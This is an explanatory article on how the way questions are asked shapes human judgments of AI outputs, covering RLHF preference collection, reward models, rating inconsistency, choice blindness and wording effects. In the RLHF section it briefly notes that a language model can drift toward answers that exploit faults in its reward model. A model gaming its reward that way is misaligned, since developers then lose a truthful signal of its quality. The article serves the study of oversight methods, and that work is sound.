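# How the Way a Question Is Asked Changes Human Judgments of AI Systems

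## What are people asked when they oversee AI, and in what form?

Companies that build AI systems ask people to judge what those systems do. One person picks the better of two chatbot answers, another scores a summary from 1 to 5, and a programmer decides whether a coding assistant may run a command. Developers use these judgments to train a system and compare it with others, and some judgments determine what a running system may do next.

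A verdict on an AI system's output depends on the output, the evaluator who judges it, and the elicitation format, which is how the developer asks for the verdict. The format consists of the wording, the available answers, the order and layout of the items, when the question is asked, what the evaluator sees, and what they earn by answering. Many studies call the evaluator an "annotator", "rater" or "labeler".

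Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can change the answers, but AI developers know much less about the effects of their own questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the design of interfaces for collecting feedback "more of an art than a science", because there is little good research on how subtle changes to an interface affect the people using it.

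### Where human verdicts enter

During training, developers ask people which outputs they prefer and use records of their answers, called preference data, to adjust the model. For the most popular models, professional workforces produce these data. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around half a million dollars, and the data typically arrive in weekly batches over six weeks.

Evaluators ask much the same questions, but to find out which of two models people prefer. Developers can do this before a release. ChatGPT once asked Lambert to choose between two answers, nearly identical in content, from different test versions. Arena, a public site, offers any visitor the same kind of choice.

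Ordinary users also rate AI products while using them, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Constraining Participation* (2024) drew on a survey of ChatGPT users who had sent feedback, and argued that the feedback features amplify some perspectives and concerns while marginalising others.

The newest way people are asked to oversee AI is by approving what an agent does. Agents carry out tasks with tools, so a person may have to judge an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode for its programming agent, Claude Code, in which the agent needs the user's permission for most file edits, shell commands and network access. The agent can also submit a whole plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects that many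 people click through the prompts by reflex. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the format, since most single commands are probably harmless and a plan gives people more to object to.

### From a verdict to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgments to change a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. People then write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Good written answers are expensive. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single right answer to imitate, and comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

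So the developer moves on to comparisons:

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and an evaluator says which is better.
2. If several evaluators judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this as a step of its own, because it decides what becomes of disagreement.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the verdicts. This is a second model, which takes a request and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how good people would find the answer.
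4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, since otherwise it can drift toward answers that exploit faults in the reward model.

By the fourth step, the reward model scores new answers in place of the evaluators, and no person needs to read them. A quirk in how the developer asked the question in step 1 can therefore affect all of those scores.

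Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method uses the same human judgments, including any faults in them. Other developers have an AI system make the comparisons. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

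Step 3 needs a rule that connects a score with a choice. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp is the exponential function. With equal scores the formula gives 50%, a coin toss. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so evaluators should pick A 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. In training the calculation runs the other way: the developer has the choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable.

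Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters because, as Lambert points out, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The format therefore affects this gap only when it helps one kind of answer more than the other. For example, if 73 of 100 evaluators choose answer A, and 80 choose it after a change of layout, the fitted gap rises from about 1 to about 1.4, even though neither answer has changed.

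The formula assumes that each answer has a fixed underlying strength and that an evaluator's choice is a noisy reading of it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the premise as people having an underlying reward function that governs their feedback. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) splits it into three assumptions: the evaluator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling evaluators' judgments recovers the true signal when they disagree.

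They accept that this is a reasonable approximation when one answer is plainly better and everyone understands the question in the same way. It is less reliable for questions about values, where people may construct a preference while they answer. The third assumption can fail even when everyone has a firm view. If half the evaluators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the formula gives a gap of zero, just as it does when nobody prefers either one.

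### The common formats

The table gives a typical question for each format.

| Format | Typical question | Where evaluators meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | Training data |
| Comparison with a tie | Is A better, is B better, or is it a tie? | Arena |
| Graded comparison | How much better is one answer than the other, from "A much better" to "B much better"? | Training data |
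| Ranking | Put these four answers in order, best first. | Training data |
| Absolute rating | How helpful is this answer, from 0 to 3? | Training data, evaluation |
| Thumbs up or down | Was this answer good or bad? | Chat products |
| Rule check | Does this answer break the rule "Do not offer financial advice"? | Safety training |
| Written comment | What should the answer have done differently? | Research on richer feedback |
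| Action approval | May the agent run this command? | Coding agents |
| Plan approval | Should the agent go ahead with this plan? | Coding agents |

Evaluators usually get more than the short question on the screen. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle more than text, used an absolute rating of helpfulness from 0 to 3. Its instructions told evaluators to leave safety and moral responsibility out of the score and to give a 0 to answers without depth or detail. An evaluator who follows them can give a dangerous answer full marks, because the score measures helpfulness only as the instructions define it.

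Developers also discard some of the information in evaluators' judgments. Lambert describes graded comparisons on a five-point scale, where the midpoint is a tie, and on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic used the eight-point scale but reduced each judgment to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. The winner of a comparison may also be a bad response, since both responses may be false. An absolute rating could reveal that, though ratings and comparisons do not always agree on which response is better.

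### Stable, valid, truthful

Judging whether a format works well takes more than one standard. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public collection of people's choices between different models' answers. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who had succeeded Zuma in 2018, and advised checking a recent source.

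A consistent judgment can still be wrong. An evaluator who stopped following South African politics in 2017 might wrongly pick Zuma today, next month, and when the two answers swap places on the screen.

Stability means that a person gives the same verdict on the same thing at another time or in an equivalent format. Truthfulness covers both accuracy, which means that the verdict is right, and sincerity, which means that evaluators report what they believe. The evaluator in this example is sincere but inaccurate. A second evaluator might know who the president is and still click on the first answer to finish the batch quickly. That verdict would be insincere, but it could be accurate by chance.

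A question is valid if it measures what the developer meant it to measure. Suppose the developer wants to know which answer is correct, but the question on the screen is "Which do you prefer?" Some people will choose an answer because it is short. Their responses are honest, but they don't measure correctness. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while others read it as "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Repeating a question is a good way to check whether responses are stable, but it can miss this kind of misunderstanding completely, because the evaluator will give the same response each time.

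### Three reasons to ask, three tests of a format

Which of these properties matters most depends on why the developer is asking people. Coyne, at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles an evaluator can have.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, evaluators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. One such question is "Which best fits company policy?" To test the format, the designers judge a sample of cases themselves. A good format brings the evaluators' verdicts close to the designers', including any the designers got wrong.

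In the second role, evaluators supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the verdict should match the fact. Where nobody can check the fact directly, Coyne allows agreement between evaluators as a sign that they are converging on something real, though an imperfect one, because people with the same outdated news would agree on Zuma. The evidence may also concern a community's attitudes, as in "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A good format for such questions reflects the division of opinion rather than seeking agreement, so if 40% of a community finds a song lyric offensive, it returns about 40%.

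The third role is authority. A representative group of people, ideally chosen at random, gets a say in what the system does because of who they are, much as a legislature does. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election had a factual result, but a refusal to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. In this case, a format can be tested only by whether the right people took part and whether the developer counted their answers fairly, not by the designers' own answers or agreement between evaluators. Arguably, the question should also let people say what they think without steering them.

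Suppose a new layout raises agreement between evaluators from 60% to 80%. This might help a developer who wants factual answers, provided the evaluators agree on the right ones. But if the developer wants to measure how divided a community is, the new layout may hide real disagreement.

Evaluators often can't tell which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but left open whether to judge this by company policy, the evaluator's own judgment or the community's. In the same year, Anthropic mostly let its evaluators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions partly explain why evaluators so often disagree, but lists the effect of instructions among the questions that still need experiments. Coyne proposes collecting judgments on each quality separately and giving evaluators a role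 suited to each. This would take more computation, and how to weigh the qualities against each other remains unsolved.

### RLHF by the standards of survey research

A labeling task looks much like a web survey on the screen. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) examines how similar the two are. A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels teach a model patterns so that it can predict the labels of items nobody has judged. Both need accurate answers from the right people.

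D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, judge RLHF by the standards that follow from this and find that current practice falls short on four in particular. The first is construct validity, which is validity in the sense above, or whether the question measures "helpfulness" rather than something else. The second is the definition of the population, since survey researchers have to say whose views the answers represent. The third is aggregation, or how many answers are combined into one signal. The fourth is interpretation, or what anyone may conclude from the result.

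Some critics trace much of the trouble with human feedback to how developers select and instruct evaluators. They say developers tell evaluators in advance what good behaviour is and filter out or merge their disagreements, which leaves little of the public's variety of opinion in the data. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a comment by a researcher at a Brown University centre, also says that companies often screen people for agreeable preferences and then tell them what their preferences should mean.

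D'Alonzo and colleagues add that RLHF is also a form of content moderation, because the verdicts help determine what a system will produce or suppress. A badly chosen sample gives a misleading estimate in a survey, but in RLHF it also changes what users can get from the system. The moderation rules are hard for outsiders to examine because they are embedded deep in the model.

For the history, they read OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 on, and one of their main complaints is how little these disclose. What a company discloses may also be better or worse than what it did. The rest of the field is no easier to inspect. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

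Developers can defend screening evaluators for agreement with the researchers if the evaluators only extend the designers' judgment, because the population is then just that handful of researchers. OpenAI said as much about InstructGPT. The defense fails once a company presents the result as the public's values. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for a harmful output appear to pass from the designers to the people they hired.

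## Do people already hold the judgments they are asked for?

People often have to work out what they think of an AI system's answer while they are looking at it, and the format of the question can influence them at every step. The format would matter less if they already held a judgment, because a better question would recover what a bad one had distorted.

### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering into four steps, in which people understand the question, recall what they know, combine it into a judgment, and choose the available answer that fits best. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter apply these steps to labeling AI training data.

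Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Answer A says yes in one friendly sentence. Answer B explains at some length that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and advises asking a pharmacist. An evaluator has to choose the more helpful answer.

1. She has to understand what "helpful" means here. If she takes it to mean "quick and clear", she will lean toward A before she has thought about the medicine at all.
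2. She recalls what she knows about ibuprofen. Perhaps she once read a warning in the package leaflet, but all that comes to mind is that her father took both drugs for years without trouble.
3. She weighs B's caution against A's brevity. Nobody has told her how much either should count.
4. She has to choose an answer. Perhaps she thinks the two are about equally good, but the screen offers only A and B. Or she prefers A and clicks on B because she expects the company to want caution.

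People can also go back to an earlier step. If the answer options ran from "dangerous" to "safe", she would realise at step 4 that the question was about safety, and she might start again.

### Satisficing, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Going through all four steps for every item is tiring, and many people don't. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how survey respondents satisfice, meaning they give the first acceptable answer to save effort. Eckman and colleagues list some of the evidence. Eye-tracking studies show that people don't read every option in a long list. People also tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the subject, and they take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Some choose the same position on the screen for every question. Others notice that "yes" brings up follow-up questions and start saying "no".

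An evaluator of AI outputs has similar temptations. If she must write an explanation each time she marks an answer as harmful, she has a reason to mark fewer. Her task is also more repetitive than most surveys, and she often decides for herself when to stop.

More effort would improve the answers of an evaluator who satisfices, but it does little for someone who has no opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when the same people answered political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly, and many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A weak correlation could also mean that people had changed their minds, but non-attitudes also do not predict what people do or fit their views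 on related matters.

People often have something between no opinion and a settled one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while they answer, from whatever seems relevant at the time. That would explain why people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher, and why their choices change when someone describes the same facts in different words.

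The evaluator in the ibuprofen example cares about both safety and brevity. A reminder about patient safety at the top of the screen would probably lead her to favor B, and a word count under each answer would probably lead her to favor A. Either verdict would be sincere. She may not have had a verdict before seeing the screen, so the developer has to decide which considerations she should have in mind and can't look for a format that leaves her preference unchanged.

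### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Measuring how common these problems are in AI training data requires evaluators who judged the same thing twice, and few datasets include them. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that nearly met this requirement.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. The *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100, and gave them an example for each end of the scale. A question about the weather in Seattle was a 0, and a question about how to traffic children was a 100.

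Ghafouri and colleagues computed the similarity between prompts to find very similar pairs that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an evaluator's score shifts.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Quality of answers | Harmfulness of requests |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
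| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median evaluator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs from PRISM, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause:

- They put 25 down to non-attitudes. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100.
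- They put 14 down to constructed preferences. Someone gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
- Four looked like mistakes about the task. One model had simply repeated the user's words, and an evaluator gave this answer 47 points and 1 point.
- In one case they thought the evaluator had a real but unsettled view.

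PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they examined seven pairs of similar requests instead and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone had rated both requests in an equivalent pair, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

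In each of the other four pairs, the researchers expected one request to get the higher harm rating. Evaluators reversed this order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One evaluator gave a rating of 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the evaluators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated majority votes by panels of five evaluators, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. They report that removing the inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority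 verdict for 18.6% of requests.

### How much of this holds up?

The 44 identical cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had also looked at identical answers, but without selecting for large gaps. By coincidence, they too found 44 cases, in which one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean of 35.4 when different people rated the same answer. Kirk and colleagues attributed part of the small gaps to the slider, which makes it hard to hit the same number twice.

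Most of these duplicates came from two related models that had answered one prompt in the same words, so people probably saw both copies at once, which would have made it easy to score them consistently. Some of the 44 inconsistent cases may also have been two copies on one screen, because after the first turn of a conversation PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side. An evaluator may have scored identical answers differently because the page seemed to call for a winner. Such a gap would still be a fault in the data, but it wouldn't show that anyone's view had changed over time.

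The classification depends heavily on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues called an inconsistency a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk predictably ended up in that category. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and inattention could explain some of these cases just as well. They respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly.

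The percentages also have problems. For PRISM, an appendix to the paper lists 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683 at the same similarity threshold, with 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which makes at most 48,066 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The larger pool may therefore consist mostly of such pairs. If so, a gap of 15 points often means only that one answer was better.

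The 240 inconsistent pairs for PluriHarms include the four pairs of requests that were never supposed to be equivalent. Based on figures derived from the appendix, the evaluator rated the worse request as more harmful in about 106 of the 240 cases, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought a sensible person would.

The results for the equivalent pairs are better evidence, but there are only three such pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent. In one pair, both requests ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but one specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". An evaluator could reasonably rate the second as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey with two reworded pairs, but it had only 15 participants.

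People who answer near the end of a scale also look consistent because their scores have little room to differ. The pair of equivalent questions with the most consistent ratings asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Almost everyone thought both questions were harmless, and each had an average rating of 6.2. For this pair, 89% of evaluators gave two scores within 15 points of each other, compared with only 58% for the reactor pair.

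The same effect may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one evaluator rates five requests about self-harm 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because she distinguishes research questions from dangerous ones, while another rates all five at least 95. The second evaluator counts as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues correct for how much each person's ratings vary overall, but this helps only partly, because a strict evaluator may give the highest ratings to every request on grave themes and still use the whole scale for other themes.

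It is also unclear where the 18.6% comes from. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts flip when only the more consistent evaluators vote, and 11 flip when only the less consistent ones do. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to add up the results of two opposite filters. If so, removing only the less consistent half flips about 11% of verdicts. Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues drew 64% of the requests from the middle of the harm range, where a few points can change the verdict.

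Some evaluators clearly give the same thing very different scores. How often this happens is still unknown, but the headline percentages are probably too high.

### Evaluators who defend the answer they rejected

In 2005, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, made the same swap with people comparing AI answers.

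Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better answer in 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page, which usually showed only the answer they had chosen. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants didn't object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any. One participant chose a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate" when shown it.

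Wu takes the result as evidence that people construct their preferences. But a person can have a stable preference for an answer and still be unable to recognise that answer a minute later. The participants had read two unfamiliar texts once, and on the next page they had nothing to compare the text with. They also had little reason to suspect that the information on the website was false. Nobody asked them to judge the same pair again, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently. Wu lists that test as future work.

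The written explanations give some idea of what was happening. AI raters sorted them by content, and Wu checked the results:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the person noticed | 9% |
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific, e.g. "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice and not the text in front of them. They seem to have remembered what they liked, and either not read the page or not bothered to object. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any of the swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The 21% who praised details of the swapped answer are the best evidence that people can make up reasons for a choice they never made, though they too may have liked both answers.

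In other experiments that Wu cites, the false feedback also changed later choices. People who believed they had chosen a face were more likely to choose it the next time, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If the same happens with AI answers, a page that reminds evaluators of their earlier verdicts could make those verdicts more stable without making them more accurate.

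### What wrong labels do to a reward model

The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because a labeling platform normally records the click, and Wu made the swaps after the click. To find out how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu ran a separate experiment with no human participants. Wu swapped the winner and the loser in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, then trained reward models on the result.

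When Wu swapped about 16% of the labels, the average gap between the winner's score and the loser's fell by half in a reward model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved when about 33% were swapped. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, meaning how often they pick the right winner, and this changed little. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

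The Bradley-Terry formula shows how both can be true. If 73% of evaluators prefer answer A, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. Swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers A's share to about 64% and the gap to just under 0.6. A still wins, so a test that counts only winners doesn't detect the change.

An evaluator who has no opinion and picks at random will choose the correct label half the time, so swapping 16% of labels does about as much damage as replacing 32% of them with random picks. Many of the labels would have to come from such evaluators before the smaller model's score gap fell by half.

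Labeling errors do more damage when they are concentrated among pairs with similar scores. The reward model lost nearly all of its signal when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. This matters because people are likely to be least consistent when comparing answers of similar quality.

Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than choosing at random, although the scores it gave its chosen answers rose steadily as it had more to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the model was working. Wu tested only small reward models, and larger ones may tolerate more errors.

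### Weak preferences and clear differences

A person who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday may still have a preference. In economists' random-utility models, each option has a fixed value for a person plus a random part that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to think about constructed preferences. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

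A person who chooses one option 75% of the time will make the same choice twice with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. They will therefore contradict themselves 37.5% of the time. The model predicts this much inconsistency from someone who has a preference, so the inconsistency doesn't show that they lack one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has one of the few real retests. Participants compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs again. In 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, they preferred the same answer both times. A random-utility model would predict 68% agreement if everyone picked their favourite answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68.

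People who had originally called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". This difference would fit with people judging clear differences more reliably, though with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Because of it, the researchers kept only the "much better" verdicts for training and testing their model.

Disagreements between people follow a similar pattern. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one.

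Stability also depends on what people have to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators rated how similar two answers were, and saw some pairs again much later with the answers in reverse order. Each evaluator's ratings hardly changed, but different evaluators agreed much less about whether two answers had the same meaning than about whether they had the same form. Evaluators seem to have had steady but different ideas of what "similar meaning" was.

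Average judgments can be stable even if individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should go in chatbot answers. When the data were repeatedly split at random, the two halves gave nearly identical results, with a reliability above 0.96 (1 is perfect). Random errors mostly cancel out in a large enough group, but an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction remains because it affects both halves.

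The random-utility model can absorb variation that has nothing to do with the format. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish an evaluator who is torn between two answers from one who has no opinion, and that it counts an effect of wording or screen position as part of the answer's value. This is the main weakness of the random-utility defense. A developer can detect these problems only by asking again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and showing some items in a different wording. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000.

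## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

When a developer rewords a question and people's verdicts change, the new wording may have swayed them without changing the question's meaning, or it may have created a different question. Asking whether an AI system should be "forbidden" from giving medical advice means the same as asking whether it should "not be allowed" to, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording. But whether an answer is rude and whether it breaks a rule against rudeness are different questions, so someone could consistently say yes to the first and no to the second.

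### Different words for the same question

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment with two versions of a poll question. Some Americans were asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?", and 62% said no. Others got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow", and only 46% said yes. *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure, reports that Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) gives the common explanation that "forbid" has extreme connotations. Someone who mildly dislikes such speeches may say no to both questions, because "allow" suggests approving of the speeches and "forbid" suggests having the police stop them.

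Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same gap in American surveys in the 1970s, although by then fewer people wanted to stop the speeches under either wording.

In a better-known experiment from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman varied how they described two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and only 22% chose it.

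In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated both experiments with 36 groups of participants. The forbid/allow effect was about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 in Rugg's data, and the gain/loss effect was roughly 0.6, compared with 1.1 originally. Both effects are therefore real, but the second may not be purely an effect of wording. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two descriptions different meanings. The effect vanished when he made clear that the numbers were exact. A person approving an agent's plan could likewise read "this will keep 950 of your 1,000 files" as "at least 950".

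The third classic result has not held up. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average, while the other had a very close relationship with the child but traveled a lot for work. 64% of people chose the second parent when asked who should get custody, and 55% chose the same parent when asked who should be denied it. The two figures would add up to 100% if the wording made no difference, so Shafir concluded that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. There is therefore little reason to expect that "Which answer is worse?" will systematically favor a different kind of answer from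 "Which answer is better?".

Wording effects of this kind probably matter most when the developer needs a yes-or-no answer, because comparing two answers cancels out anything that affects both equally.

### Is the feature there, or is the rule broken?

The largest study of wording in AI training data, *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), compared two questions that an engineer might treat as interchangeable. The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people answer each question about every item.

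One group answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the features were present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted any yes as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

The questions about features produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically find the same number. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals.

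Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rules could harm its owner, while calling it "large" by mistake is just a bad description. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, also read the result as a sign that evaluators consider the consequences of their labels. This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the participants for their reasons.

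The researchers tested some other explanations. Telling the first group what the judgment was about, for example whether clothes could be worn in an office, did not close the gap. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference on a sample of the items, so the result is not another case of the forbid/allow effect. It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features.

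Part of the gap could still come from the number of questions. Suppose people mistakenly say yes to 5% of questions about features. An item with none of the three features would then have a 14% chance of getting at least one mistaken yes and counting as a violation. With a single question about the rule, the chance would be 5%.

Mistakes that add up can't explain why people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging the rule. But those people were picking reasons from a list, and some may have stopped after one or two. An experiment that showed everyone the code and kept the three yes/no questions would separate these explanations.

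Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well each classifier predicted people's judgments of whether the rule was broken. The classifiers trained on feature labels predicted too many violations. The drop in accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

These figures treat the answers to the rule question as correct. That makes sense if the model will enforce a rule, but a model that only needs to find large dogs should learn from answers to the question about large dogs. The classifiers were also small and old by today's standards, so the loss in a current reward model could be quite different. The direction of the error still matters for safety training, because a developer who turns a policy into a checklist and counts every tick as a violation may get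 a model stricter than the people who judged cases against the policy as a whole.

### Telling people that their answers will train an AI

Telling evaluators what their labels are for could change their verdicts, if they consider the consequences of those labels. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants rejected unfair offers more often if they had been told that their choices would train an AI to make offers, even though rejecting cost them money.

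A year earlier, the same team described two such experiments in more detail in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The test statistics imply that people who were training an AI accepted fewer offers of $1 to $3, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they expected to play against the AI later, so they could have been trying to get better offers for themselves. To test this, the researchers told some participants in the second experiment that only other people would face the AI. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves.

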